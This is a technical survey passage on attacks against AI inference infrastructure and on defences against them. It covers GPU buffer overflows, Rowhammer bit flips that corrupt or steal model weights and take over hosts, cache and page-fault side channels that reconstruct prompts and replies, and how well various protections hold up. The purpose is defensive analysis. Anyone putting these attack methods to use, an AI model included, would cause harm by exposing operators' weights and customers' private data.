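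Memory errors do occur in GPU programs. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 175 GPU programs from 16 benchmark collections, which found 13 buffer overflows in seven of them. Some closely resembled the one they had planted. Automated testing of machine-learning frameworks had revealed GPU functions that crashed or returned wrong results, but nobody had shown any of these errors to be exploitable. Roh and colleagues cite user reports of out-of-bounds access in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for linear algebra, from 2020 and in a PyTorch function from 2025. The vLLM flaw of August 2026 that could give one customer another's result was also a memory error in a GPU program.

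Attackers would often struggle to redirect a GPU program even with a suitable overflow. The compiler usually keeps the return address in a register, where an overflow cannot reach it. It stores the address on the stack mainly when a function calls itself or has too many variables for the registers. Guo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's highly optimised mathematical libraries almost never store it there. *WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that 86 of 125 compiled samples of GPU code contained no jump or return that an attacker could redirect.

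A data-only attack may be enough, however, because the weights, the inputs and the prompt cache are all in global memory. An out-of-bounds write could damage the weights, and an out-of-bounds read could put another customer's data into a reply.

NVIDIA's public response has been limited. When Guo and colleagues reported their findings in October 2023, NVIDIA acknowledged the work and asked to be told when it would become public. Roh and colleagues reported GHOST-ATTACK in June 2025, with a working attack and a prototype defence, but they do not mention a reply in their paper. NVIDIA researchers Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *GPUArmor*, cite Guo and colleagues' attacks as a reason to build memory safety into future GPUs. Their paper is a research proposal and does not commit NVIDIA to a product.

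### Proposed defences

Most of the proposed defences restrict what GPU programs can do. They differ in how much they cover and in whether they work on existing GPUs.

| Defence | What it checks | Main gap | Slowdown | New hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Sanitizer | Memory accesses, during testing | Misses some errors | Over 10% | No |
| cuCatch | Bounds and use of released memory | Misses some errors; uses 12.5% more memory | 29% on average | No |
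| GPUShield | Bounds | Released memory; more than 128 blocks | 2% or less | Yes |
| GPUArmor | Bounds and use of released memory | Overflows inside one block | 2.3% on average, simulated | Yes |
| SHELL | GPU access to CPU memory | Attacks within GPU memory | About 1% in one application | No |
| WarpGuard | Destinations of jumps and returns | Changes to data; jumps it cannot analyse | Depends on how it inserts the checks | No |

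GPUArmor comes closest to general protection. It records the start and size of every block of global memory that a program reserves. The compiler adds a check before each access, and new circuits in the GPU compare the address with the record. A small cache of recent records makes this fast, because each program in the study used fewer than eight blocks at a time, even if it had reserved more than a thousand. The slowdown was 2.3% on a simulated A100 running 28 workloads in scientific computing, graphics and 5G decoding, none of which was a language model. A simpler version, which needs no recompiling, slowed a wider set of workloads, including matrix multiplication and a recommendation model, by 6% on average.

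GPUArmor also relies on some randomisation. It gives each memory block a random tag, chosen from 126 values, and stores the same tag in the unused bits of every pointer to the block. Where the compiler cannot tell which block a pointer belongs to, GPUArmor depends on the tags to detect errors, and it misses about one in 126. A server that only logged each failed attempt and drew new tags would let an attacker succeed after 126 tries on average. The operator's response matters more here than the number of tag bits, because stopping at the first failed attempt leaves the attacker with less than a 1% chance of success.

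Ibn Ziad and colleagues warn that GPUArmor does not detect errors within a large block that a program has divided up itself. This gap could be serious for inference servers, which may well reserve one large area for the prompt cache and assign parts of it to different customers. An overflow from one customer's part into another's would then pass every check, unless the server had registered each part with GPUArmor.

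SHELL, which Roh and colleagues developed against GHOST-ATTACK, addresses the narrower problem of GPU code reaching CPU memory. A modified compiler finds the CPU data that a program deliberately shares with the GPU and places it in separate 64-kilobyte blocks. A modified driver then blocks GPU access to all other CPU memory. SHELL stopped both versions of the attack and slowed a climate-data application by about 1%. The attacker's code could still run on the GPU and read or change any data there. SHELL would therefore keep an attacker from taking over the worker's CPU code through HMM, but not from sabotaging the weights. If a server doesn't use HMM, switching HMM off gives the same protection with less work.

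WarpGuard applies control-flow integrity to compiled GPU code without needing the source code, a considerable advantage with NVIDIA's closed libraries. In 77 samples of compiled code, Santos-Grueiro classified 51,621 places where the program may change course. WarpGuard protects only those where it can determine the permitted destinations, and lists the rest as unprotected. It would stop the redirection that Guo and colleagues' attacks depended on if it covered the return involved. Like control-flow integrity on the CPU, it would not detect an overflow that wrote directly to data, including the weights.

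Compute Sanitizer and cuCatch are more useful in testing than in production. If cuCatch's 29% slowdown carried over to inference, an operator with 1,000 GPUs would need about 290 more to serve the same number of requests. cuCatch would also use about 10 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte GPU's memory, and a large model may not leave that much free. The slowdown and memory use matter less during testing. Developers can run each GPU program under these tools with oversized, empty and badly shaped inputs, and correct the errors before release. The tools can only find errors that the test inputs trigger, so testing reduces the number of flaws but can't rule them out.

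Until GPUs have hardware checks, some of the most effective bounds checks can run on the CPU. The flaw that Guo and colleagues planted was dangerous because the size of a customer's input determined how much the GPU program copied. A server that compared each input's dimensions with fixed limits before starting the GPU program would have rejected the malicious input. The check runs once per request, so it would take negligible time. It would not catch errors in how a GPU program handles valid inputs.

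## Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer is an attack that changes data without writing to it, so it gets past bounds checks, which stop a program from writing to memory it should not touch. The attacker repeatedly reads their own memory, and the electrical disturbance flips bits in the memory physically next to it. Each read is legitimate, so the attack can start without a software bug. Since 2025, researchers have used Rowhammer on NVIDIA GPUs to ruin a model's accuracy, read another process's weights and take over the host computer.

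### How reading one row changes another

A memory chip stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor and arranges the capacitors in rows. To read a bit, the chip has to open its whole row, and each opening disturbs the charge in nearby rows. The chip restores all charges every few tens of milliseconds. If an attacker opens one row often enough before the next restore, a bit in a nearby row can flip.

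In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured how many times a memory row must be opened to flip bits in neighbouring rows on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. The most sensitive bits they found flipped after about 12,300 openings. The memory has a built-in defence that tracks frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers open many decoy rows to exceed that limit.

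Opening rows this fast requires a GPU program written for the purpose. The attacker in these studies could run such programs without administrator rights. The likely attackers are therefore local, such as another tenant who shares the GPU or an intruder with an ordinary account on the machine. An overflow in one of the server's own GPU programs might give a remote customer the same ability, but that would be a separate attack.

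### One bit in a weight

GPUHammer reports eight bit flips across four of the A6000's memory banks, which are blocks of rows that work independently. In the main test, the attacker and the victim took turns on one GPU. The attacker released memory containing a weak bit, and the victim's software loaded part of a model into it. This was easy to arrange because the memory manager, a common one in machine learning, reuses released memory immediately.

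The models stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The exponent's top bit is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which can dominate the model's other calculations.

One such flip cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from 57–80% to about 0.1% or less. These were the worst results in 50 attempts per model, but with one of the flips, eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the accuracy on average. Flips in the fraction made almost no difference. The team also tried 32-bit weights, but none of their flips fell on the damaging bit.

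### From one bit to all of the GPU's memory

GPUHammer damaged weights but could not read them. In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported three attacks that went further: GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. They flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which translate a program's virtual addresses into physical locations. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as ordinary data. If a flip makes one of the attacker's entries point to another page table, the attacker can edit that table and gain access to all the GPU's memory.

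*GDDRHammer*, by researchers at two American universities, hammers a row from both sides. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives an average of 129 flips per bank on the A6000, while a later paper by the GPUHammer team lists 94.8. *GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, attacks the page directory, which points to the page tables one level below. Tom's Hardware reports that the team found 202 flips on the A6000 and 1,171 on the RTX 3060, a consumer card.

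*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports only 34 bit flips in six memory banks of an A6000, nine of them in positions useful to an attacker. Preparation took about three hours for each useful flip, after which the attacker needed less than 20 seconds to gain control of the GPU's memory.

Later in 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues) produced far more bit flips than earlier attacks. Those attacks had opened the decoy rows about as often as the row that did the damage. GPUThor opens the damaging row far more often, and it worked on four workstation cards.

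The IOMMU limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. The table lists its setting for each attack that took over the host.

| Attack | Flips found | Most serious harm | IOMMU | Does error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000: 8 in four banks | Corrupted weights | Not relevant | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | A6000: 94.8 or 129 per bank | Host takeover | Off | Yes |
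| GeForge | A6000: 202; RTX 3060: 1,171 | Host takeover | Off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | A6000: 34 in six banks | Host takeover | On | Yes |
| GPUThor | A4000: 18,192; A4500: 18,756; A5000: 94,389; A6000: 57,247, each in four banks | Host takeover | On or off, depending on the error | No |

### Stolen weights and a captured host

GPUBreach is the clearest demonstration of weight theft. In about a minute and a half, the attacker copied roughly 16 gigabytes of weights from the GPU memory of a separate process running a language model with about seven billion parameters. Lin and colleagues used the copies only to identify which family each model belonged to, and left rebuilding a working model to future research. But the copy contains the weights, so a competent thief could probably reassemble them. GDDRHammer and GeForge give the attacker the same access to GPU memory and should allow the same theft.

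GPUBreach also changed a single instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's mathematical library in GPU memory. This lowered the accuracy of five models to about 0.1% without changing their weights, so a checksum of the weights alone would not have detected the attack.

To take over the host, an attacker edits a page-table entry so that it points to CPU memory. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU can then write anywhere in that memory, including where the kernel records which user has administrator rights. GDDRHammer and GeForge both require the IOMMU to be off. (Tom's Hardware gets this backwards in writing that GeForge works "even when" it is off.) The IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

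GPUBreach works with the IOMMU enabled because NVIDIA's driver has to share some memory with the GPU. The attacker forges messages in that memory, and the driver trusts the sizes they give and writes past the end of its own buffer. Rowhammer itself needs no software bug, but this last step does. It also needs a kernel address, which GPUBreach assumes the attacker can get through a side channel. That assumption is fair because kernel ASLR resists local attackers poorly.

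A successful takeover gives the intruder root access. The intruder could then open the weights file on disk, so even a model spread over many GPUs would be at risk.

### Cards and memory types that resisted

The GPUThor team tried their method on other cards in the cloud and found no flips. These included NVIDIA's A10, L4 and L40 server cards, the RTX 4090, a laptop RTX 3080 and several workstation cards of the newer Ada generation. Sims lists the Ada generation as vulnerable in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, but also writes that researchers had demonstrated flips only on the RTX 3060 and A6000.

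These negative results are weak evidence of safety. The team prepared only one gigabyte of memory on each card, and they could not tell whether the memory was more resistant to flips or its built-in defence required a different attack. The A6000 also looked fairly resistant in 2025, when tests of four banks found 8 flips, but an improved attack caused 57,247 in the 2026 four-bank tests.

Most of the largest models run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. None of these studies reports a flip on such a GPU, though the GPUHammer team tried the A100 (HBM2e) and the GPUThor team tried the A30 (HBM2). According to *GPU Memory Exploits*, a Q&A about GDDRHammer and GeForge, nobody has shown the attack to work on the H100 either. Neither Toronto paper reports a test on the H100 or any newer GPU with HBM.

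Bits in HBM can also flip. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests with special equipment in which HBM2 bits flipped after about 20,000 row openings. That is more than the 12,300 needed on the A6000, but GPUThor achieves up to 110,000 on the A6000 between refreshes. The A100 and later data-centre GPUs also have error correction inside the memory chips, which may hide single flips from an attacker without preventing them. NVIDIA's security notice lists the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include its main data-centre GPUs, among those that Rowhammer may affect. Operators of these GPUs can reasonably assume that the risk is lower than on an A6000, but nobody has published a measurement.

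### Error correction

The A6000 can store one extra byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. This lets it correct one flipped bit in the group and detect two, but three may look like a single error somewhere else, in which case the GPU changes the wrong bit and carries on. Error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 gigabytes of the A6000's 48, and slowed machine-learning workloads by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer team's tests. Some cloud providers leave it off by default.

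NVIDIA recommended error correction as its main defence, and it stopped all the attacks before GPUThor. With error correction on, GPUThor still caused 94 double errors and one triple error in four banks of an A6000. A double error makes the GPU stop, but only after about 10 milliseconds. With the IOMMU off, that was long enough for the attacker to gain root access. The triple error did not stop the GPU, and the attacker gained root access even with the IOMMU on.

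The case against error correction is therefore strong but narrow, because the evidence that an attack can defeat it with the IOMMU on rests on one triple error in one card. Error correction also lengthened the attack's preparation on the A6000 from under a minute to about four days. During that time, an operator may notice a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the GPU's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. An attacker who only wants to cause disruption needs less time, since GPUThor crashed the card about once an hour. Lin and colleagues estimate that this could keep a cloud server offline for five and a half hours a day.

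### Randomising physical placement

ASLR does not help against Rowhammer because it changes virtual addresses, and Rowhammer depends on which memory rows are physically adjacent. Weights can get a new virtual address while staying in the same physical row, next to the attacker's memory. The attacker also doesn't need to know the victim's addresses. They hammer their own memory, using timing to find rows in the same bank, since switching between two such rows is slow.

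A randomised defence would have to change the physical location of data in memory. The Toronto papers suggest several ways to do this on GPUs but test none of them.

The driver could draw a new physical layout for each run of a program. Large allocations now get the same layout every time, so an attacker can find the weak bits once and return to them later. On the A6000, finding them again would have taken most of a day with GPUHammer's method, but it takes less than a minute with GPUThor's. Changing the layout is more useful when combined with error correction. If the search takes four days, a new layout every day could well stop the attacker from finishing, provided the operator also restarts the attacker's program, which would otherwise keep its old layout.

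The driver could also put page tables in random places, but this would help against GPUBreach only if the driver kept a reserve of memory that programs cannot fill. The driver allocates page tables in 2-megabyte regions, and a 48-gigabyte card has 24,576 of these, which would give about 14.6 bits of entropy. GPUBreach fills the GPU's memory and then releases only the region where it wants the next page table to go, so without a reserve the driver has one choice and the entropy is zero. A 2-gigabyte reserve would provide 1,024 regions, or 10 bits.

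Random placement also works better if most places are safe. GPUBreach found 45 flips per gigabyte, or about one weak bit for every 11 regions. GPUThor found 114,488 per gigabyte on the same model of card, or about 224 in an average region. At that rate, wherever the driver put a page table, it would be next to a row that an attacker could use.

The attacker would still have to make the corrupted entry point to another page table. According to GPUBreach's figures, filling 48 gigabytes with small allocations creates about 48 page-table regions, so an entry pointing to a random location has about a 1 in 500 chance of reaching one. If each try takes 20 seconds and a miss does no harm, the attacker would succeed in under three hours on average, unless the operator stopped the program after its first suspicious error.

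Randomising the position of the weights offers even less protection. GPUHammer moved the victim's memory by a random distance before each attempt and still needed only about eight attempts to succeed. The attacker doesn't have to hit a particular weight, because earlier research suggests that a bit flip in any one of nearly half of a model's weights can do serious damage. Random placement doesn't prevent theft either, since an attacker who controls the page tables can copy the whole memory and use the victim's tables to put the pieces in order.

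Moving the rows themselves is the most promising form of randomisation. Researchers have designed memory controllers for CPUs that relocate a row once a program has opened it too often, before its neighbours lose too much charge. To protect an A6000 from GPUThor, the controller would have to move the attacker's row about nine times between refreshes, or more often to leave a safety margin. Each move uses memory bandwidth, which inference servers need for reading weights. The GPUThor paper notes that nobody has measured this overhead on GPUs, and existing cards could not get this defence through a software update.

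### Separation and driver fixes

Other defences stop particular harms without relying on chance.

| Defence | Corrupted weights | Weights read from GPU memory | Host takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Prevents nearly all | Delays | Delays |
| One customer per GPU | Protects other customers | Protects other customers | Does not prevent |
| Page tables kept away from data | Does not prevent | Should prevent | Should prevent |
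| IOMMU on | Does not prevent | Does not prevent | Stops GDDRHammer and GeForge |
| Input checks in the driver | Does not prevent | Does not prevent | Stops GPUBreach's last step if the IOMMU is on |
| Random physical placement | Little effect | Delays | Delays |

Giving each customer a whole GPU keeps an attacker's memory rows away from other customers' weights. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature separates customers on a single card by assigning them different memory channels. GPUHammer predicts that this would prevent one customer from corrupting another's data, but GPUBreach lists the feature's effect on its own attack as unknown. A customer with a whole GPU could still try to take over the host, and from there might reach the other GPUs. Keeping all outside code off the machine is safer for valuable weights.

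Keeping page tables away from ordinary data would be a better use of a driver update than placing them at random. The driver already puts a program's first page tables far from its data, and mixes later ones with data only when that region is full. A larger reserve of 48 regions, if that is enough, would take up about 100 megabytes, or 0.2% of an A6000's memory. The attacker would then have no rows next to a page table. They could still, in theory, make the GPU hammer the tables by looking up addresses repeatedly, but Lin and colleagues expect this to be harder than on a CPU because GPU memory responds more slowly.

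Checking every message from the GPU would fix the driver flaw that lets GPUBreach take over the host. The GPUBreach team found dozens of places where the driver trusts data from the GPU, so fixing only the one they exploited would not be enough. They reported the attack in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice. The GPUThor team reported its attack in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked the team to keep it confidential until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a notice. Sims knew of no real-world Rowhammer attacks on GPUs when the page-table attacks became public.

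## Randomised code paths and data locations against cache spying

A spy program can work out which memory locations another program uses by watching the processor's cache, which keeps copies of recently used data. ASLR offers little protection because the layout stays fixed while the spy keeps watching. Researchers have tried repeatedly changing the code or moving the data as the program runs.

### One table and one secret

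Suppose a program has a table of 256 four-byte entries and looks up entry number p XOR k, where p is a byte the attacker knows and k is a byte of a secret key. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The cache handles memory in 64-byte lines, so each line holds 16 entries and the table fills 16 lines.

In a Prime+Probe attack, the attacker fills the cache with their own data, lets the victim run, and then times reads of that data to find which line the victim used. If p is 0 and the victim used line 9 (counting from 0), the entry was between 144 and 159. The upper four bits of k must then be 1001, which leaves 16 possible values of k instead of 256.

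Real caches are noisy, so attackers repeat the measurement many times. In *Software Grand Exposure*, Brasser, Müller and colleagues (2017) used Prime+Probe against an Intel SGX enclave, a memory area that the processor protects even from the operating system. They extracted 70% of a 2,048-bit RSA key from 300 decryptions, which is enough to work out the rest.

ASLR would move the table, so the attacker would not know at first which line is line 0. But 16 lookups, one for each value of p's upper four bits, touch all 16 lines, and the lowest of these is line 0. Without noise, the attacker therefore needs only 16 observations to overcome ASLR. The attacker may not need even those in the L1 cache, the smallest and fastest, because ASLR moves data by whole pages of 4,096 bytes, and the position of data in the L1 cache usually depends only on its position within a page.

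Shuffling the table's lines would hide k from this attack, because the attacker would no longer know their order. But a single shuffle protects the key only until the program uses a line when the attacker knows which entry the program needs, for example while it fills the table in order.

### Switching between copies of the code

In 2015, Crane, Homescu and colleagues tried randomising the code that uses such a table (*Thwarting Cache Side-Channel Attacks Through Dynamic Software Diversity*). Their compiler makes ten copies of each chosen function, or of smaller blocks of code. All the copies compute the same result, but each contains extra memory reads in different places. The program keeps switching between copies at random, so encrypting the same text twice with the same key leaves different traces in the cache. The table stays where it is, and the extra reads hide the real lookups.

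The team tested this on AES, whose lookups follow the p XOR k pattern, as implemented in the widely used encryption library libgcrypt. They used Prime+Probe and Evict+Time, in which the attacker clears part of the cache and checks whether the next encryption takes longer. Guessing the 128-bit key at random, four bits at a time, gets 8 bits right on average. Against the diversified code, Prime+Probe recovered only 13 or 14 bits correctly. Evict+Time recovered 20 when the program varied the extra reads at run time, and 48 in a version with less overhead that did not vary them.

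More observations weakened the protection. With four times as many measurements, Prime+Probe got 34 bits right against the lower-overhead version, and with eight times as many it got 42. Evict+Time went from 48 correct bits to 70 with four times as many. Crane and colleagues called the improvement marginal and a realistic attack still infeasible. Their view is partly justified, because the attacker does not know which bits are right and a real server would be slower and noisier to measure. But the number of bits Prime+Probe got right tripled, and collecting the largest set of measurements took only about five minutes.

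This erosion is expected of a defence that adds noise. Averaging n observations reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so a defence that makes the noise ten times stronger forces the attacker to collect about 100 times as many. This helps only if the key changes before the attacker finishes.

AES encryption took about twice as long with the lower-overhead version and up to 2.9 times as long with the stronger one. The slowdown was smaller for a whole service, an Apache server sending encrypted files, which took 1.25 times as long with the lower-overhead version and up to 2.1 times as long with the stronger one.

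### Moving the data while the program runs

*DR.SGX* (Brasser, Capkun and colleagues, 2017) randomises where data is stored instead of randomising the code. Its compiler adds a calculation before most memory accesses in an enclave to find the data's current random location. DR.SGX moves data in blocks of 64 bytes, the size of a cache line, because the attacker cannot observe anything smaller. It calculates each location by encrypting the block's number with a secret key, rather than using a simpler list of locations, because lookups in a list would leave their own traces in the cache.

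DR.SGX then keeps reshuffling by copying blocks one by one from the old layout to a new one with a different key, while a marker tracks its progress. Once every block has moved, it starts again. It copies blocks at random moments among the program's own accesses, and the writes bypass the cache so that the attacker cannot see where a block goes.

DR.SGX can adjust how often it reshuffles data. It stores recently calculated data locations, and each time it has to calculate one that isn't stored, it also moves data to the new layout with a probability of one half. A program that keeps using the same data would rarely trigger this, and one benchmark made about 170 billion accesses per reshuffle. DR.SGX can therefore also force a new calculation after it has used stored locations a set number of times.

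| Forced calculation | Average accesses per complete reshuffle | Average added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.6 million | 3.39 times the original |
| Every 256 accesses | 1.5 million | 4.01 times |
| Every 64 accesses | 620,000 | 5.20 times |
| Every 16 accesses | 230,000 | 9.33 times |

Brasser and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for DR.SGX's security but did not report testing it against a real attack. They assumed an attacker who sees every cache line the program uses, in order and without noise. If a program uses 25 different entries of a 50-entry table, this attacker faces about 2^131 possible arrangements.

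The defence is weakest when a secret lookup soon follows a predictable one. If the two are m₁ accesses apart and a complete reshuffle takes m₂ accesses, the chance that both fall within the same layout is (m₂ − m₁ + 1)/m₂. At the fastest setting in the table, a gap of 1,000 accesses gives a chance of 99.6%. The copying adds some noise that makes the right accesses harder to find, but Brasser and colleagues accept that some enclaves would remain vulnerable.

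Unlike switching between copies of the code, reshuffling limits how many observations an attacker can combine. In one benchmark, the program performed about 300 decryptions while DR.SGX reshuffled the memory 8.8 times, so an attacker could collect at most 34 comparable traces. The RSA attack needed 300, and another team's attack on AES needed 9,600. But Brasser and colleagues cite an attack that recovered an AES key from only ten runs by interrupting the enclave very often. The comparison is loose because these attacks targeted different ciphers, but 34 traces may be enough for an attack.

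### Removing the pattern altogether

A program can avoid the problem by making the same memory accesses whatever the secret is. In the small example, it would read all 16 lines for every lookup and keep only the entry it needs. The cache would then look the same for every key, so the attacker would learn no more from a million observations than from one. Each lookup would take 16 reads instead of one. For AES, programs can also use processor instructions that need no table.

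A programmer has to know which accesses depend on a secret, and these are easy to overlook. For example, the RSA attackers' second target was a program that indexes human DNA, and its use of a hash table revealed whether a genome contained repeating sequences of a kind that can identify people. Keeping a sensitive table out of the cache would be simpler, but AES ran 75 times slower when Crane and colleagues tried this.

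Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides the memory access pattern of any program. It encrypts and repeatedly shuffles the data and adds fake accesses, so that the visible accesses do not depend on the real ones. It also needs a private place to record where each piece of data is. An enclave has no such place, so it would have to hide its accesses to that record too. According to Brasser and colleagues, systems that ran whole programs this way had overheads of 5 to 15 times, even with specialised hardware.

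DR.SGX is attractive for a large program with secret-dependent accesses that nobody has identified. Constant access is much better for a program with only a few known lookups, because the extra reads affect only those lookups.

### What a language model looks up

Most of a dense language model needs no protection from cache spying, because it reads all its weights in the same order for every input. DR.SGX would therefore slow the main calculations without hiding anything useful. But in a few steps, the memory accesses depend on the text.

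In the embedding lookup, the model fetches a row of numbers for each token. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on this step in programs that run models on personal computers. These programs often map the model file directly into memory, so a spy program that opens the same file shares the same physical memory. The spy program removes a row from the cache and later times how long it takes to read. A fast read means the model has used the row in the meantime.

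The reconstructed replies differed from the originals by 5.2% of their characters on average, and the prompts by 17.3%. Prompts were harder to reconstruct because the model processes their tokens together, which scrambles the order. ASLR did not hinder the attack, because the spy calculated each row's position from the public file format and shared the memory with the victim regardless of the address of the victim's copy. If the spy and victim did not share memory, Gao and colleagues expect that ASLR would obscure the rows until the attacker learned their positions by experiment.

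The attack worked on all ten programs tested when the model ran on the CPU. When the model ran on a GPU, the attack failed only on Hugging Face Transformers, because that program also did the embedding lookup on the GPU. A server that keeps the whole model on GPUs should therefore be safe from this attack. But GPUs have their own caches, and Gao and colleagues note that NVIDIA's drivers place data in memory fairly predictably, which could help an attacker spy on those caches.

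Turning the model's tokens back into text requires another lookup, usually on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, spied on the table that holds each token's text. They watched the program's shared code to see when a lookup was about to happen, then used Prime+Probe on the L1 cache. That cache has only 64 distinguishable positions, whereas the models had vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, so many tokens looked alike. They used a language model trained on such traces to choose among these tokens based on context.

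When the attack targeted a laptop running Phi-3-mini, the model with the smaller vocabulary, an AI judge found that 58% of the reconstructed openings and 85% of the reconstructed whole replies had the same meaning as the originals. Against OpenClaw, a live AI agent, the attack recovered the meaning of only 30% of the openings.

This experiment also gives some evidence about randomising a table only once. Hugging Face's library uses a random number to place table entries, so their arrangement may change each time the library starts. The other library tested, llama.cpp, keeps its table in token-number order. With Phi-3-mini on the laptop, the attack recovered 59% of the openings from the randomised table and 58% from the ordered one. With Llama 3, which has the larger vocabulary, it recovered 26% and 40% respectively. The libraries differ in other ways, so randomisation may not explain the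 gap with Llama 3, but it did not stop the attack.

The attacker gets past the random layout by sending prompts to the server and watching the cache during the replies. Weiss and colleagues needed 250 queries, or about six minutes, to learn enough of the layout to recover over 55% of the openings. The queries were requests for the model to repeat lists of tokens, which an operator might notice. Ordinary questions worked almost as well, but the attacker needed about 7,650 of them and three hours.

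### Experts and skipped neurons

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and chooses a few of them for each token. This saves computation but makes the choice of weights depend on the text. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, uses 6 of 64 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. There are about 75 million ways to choose 6 from 64, so even one layer's choice could in principle distinguish every token in the vocabulary, although the model does not use all combinations equally.

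*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's choice of experts reveals what a text is about. Workloads differed clearly for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts between prompts about the common cold and haemophilia, but for only 85 between prompts about two kinds of cancer. Using side channels on CPUs and GPUs, the paper reports inferring patients' private inputs with 99.8% success and reconstructing 92.8% of the model's replies. The attacker needed considerable access, though. The CPU attacks required a program on the victim's processor core, and the GPU attacks required the GPU's performance counters, which an operator can withhold from other users.

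Some servers skip the weights of neurons that are inactive for the current token, so a dense model's memory accesses also depend on the prompt. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked one such server, PowerInfer, running inside a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. The attacker controlled the host computer and monitored page faults, the interruptions that occur when a program tries to use a blocked memory page. Watching page faults is coarser than cache spying but much less noisy. By tracking just 100 neurons, the team recovered prompts and replies almost word for word.

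Jo and colleagues assumed that the virtual machine used ASLR for both the server and the kernel. The randomisation did not help, because the host could observe the machine reading the weights from disk and see which memory pages it filled next. This let the attacker locate the weights while the server was loading them.

| Attack | What depends on the text | Where the attacker must be | Does ordinary ASLR help? |
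|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Row of the embedding table | Same machine, able to open the model file | No |
| Weiss and colleagues | Entry in the table of token texts | Same processor core | Only until the attacker learns the layout |
| Ding and colleagues | Choice of experts | Same core, or access to GPU counters | Probably not, since the attacker shares the model library or reads counters |
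| Jo and colleagues | Neurons the server does not skip | In control of the host | No |

Cache-spying attacks threaten prompts and replies much more than weights. Most require the attacker to run a program on the same machine, whereas an ordinary customer can attempt timing attacks on shared prompt caches.

### Randomising a model's lookups

Nobody seems to have published a test of a defence that keeps randomising these lookups while the model runs. Weiss and colleagues suggest reshuffling the table of token texts, but say an attacker could learn each new layout. The overheads below are estimates, and the conclusions drawn from them are inferences from how the attacks work.

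The objection is strong if the server reshuffles once an hour, since learning a layout takes six minutes. It is much weaker if each customer has a separately shuffled copy of the table, because the attacker's queries would then reveal only the layout of the attacker's copy. At 128 bytes per entry, a table of 128,000 tokens needs about 16 megabytes, so copies for 1,000 customers would take about 16 gigabytes. A spy could still see signs that a token had recurred, so the server should also change each customer's layout between replies.

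The server would have to calculate each entry's location, as DR.SGX does, because an ordinary index would leak in the same way as the table. This should add very little time, since the server would need only one calculation per token. DR.SGX is slow because it does this for most of a program's memory accesses.

Adding fake lookups looks less promising, although an experiment by Weiss and colleagues suggests noise would have some effect. When they randomly deleted, inserted or replaced 15% of the symbols their attack had extracted from the cache, the share of openings recovered fell from 58% to about 30%. But they had trained the reconstruction model on clean data, and an attacker who expected noise could train on noisy data instead.

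Constant access may be practical for this table as well. The server would read all 16 megabytes for every token, which would take about 0.8 milliseconds at an assumed 20 gigabytes a second. Weiss and colleagues treat 10 to 30 milliseconds between tokens as typical, so the scan would add roughly 3% to 8% to that time. A server that handles many conversations at once would need to share each scan between them. The scan would hide even the repetition of tokens, which a shuffled table reveals.

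The same approach works for embeddings. Mathematically, the lookup multiplies the whole table by a list of zeros with a single 1, and programs fetch one row only because it is faster. For 128,000 tokens with 4,096 two-byte numbers each, the table is about one gigabyte. A dense model with eight billion two-byte weights already reads around 16 gigabytes per step, so reading the whole table would add about 7% to that. Operators whose programs do the lookup on the CPU could first stop sharing the model file between programs. Gao and colleagues found that this made loading 17% slower in llama.cpp.

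Hiding which experts the model uses is harder. The experts are too large for each customer to have a shuffled copy, and an attacker could relearn a shared layout by sending more prompts. Running every expert for every token would hide the choice, but Ding and colleagues report that using only a few cuts computation by 85%, so running them all would take almost seven times as much.

A busy server may already get some protection from processing many customers' tokens together. If 64 tokens each choose 6 of 64 experts evenly and independently, each expert has only a 0.2% chance of being idle. A spy who sees only which experts ran would therefore learn almost nothing, but one who can measure each expert's workload would still learn something.

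Keeping other people's programs off the machine would stop the cache attacks without changing the model. If that is impossible, the operator can stop two programs from sharing a processor core at the same time. Weiss and colleagues say this blocks their attack, but cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%. Preventing core sharing would not stop Gao and colleagues' attack, which also works between cores, or an attacker who controls the host. Against an attacker who controls the host, a PowerInfer operator would do better to stop skipping neurons and accept slower replies.

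## Recovering weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions

Cache spying reveals little about a dense model's weights. But a working GPU also emits a faint electromagnetic signal that depends partly on the numbers it is processing. Researchers have recovered thousands of weights from small GPUs by measuring this signal for days. Nobody appears to have recovered a large language model's weights this way as of October 2026.

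### Matching guesses to a signal

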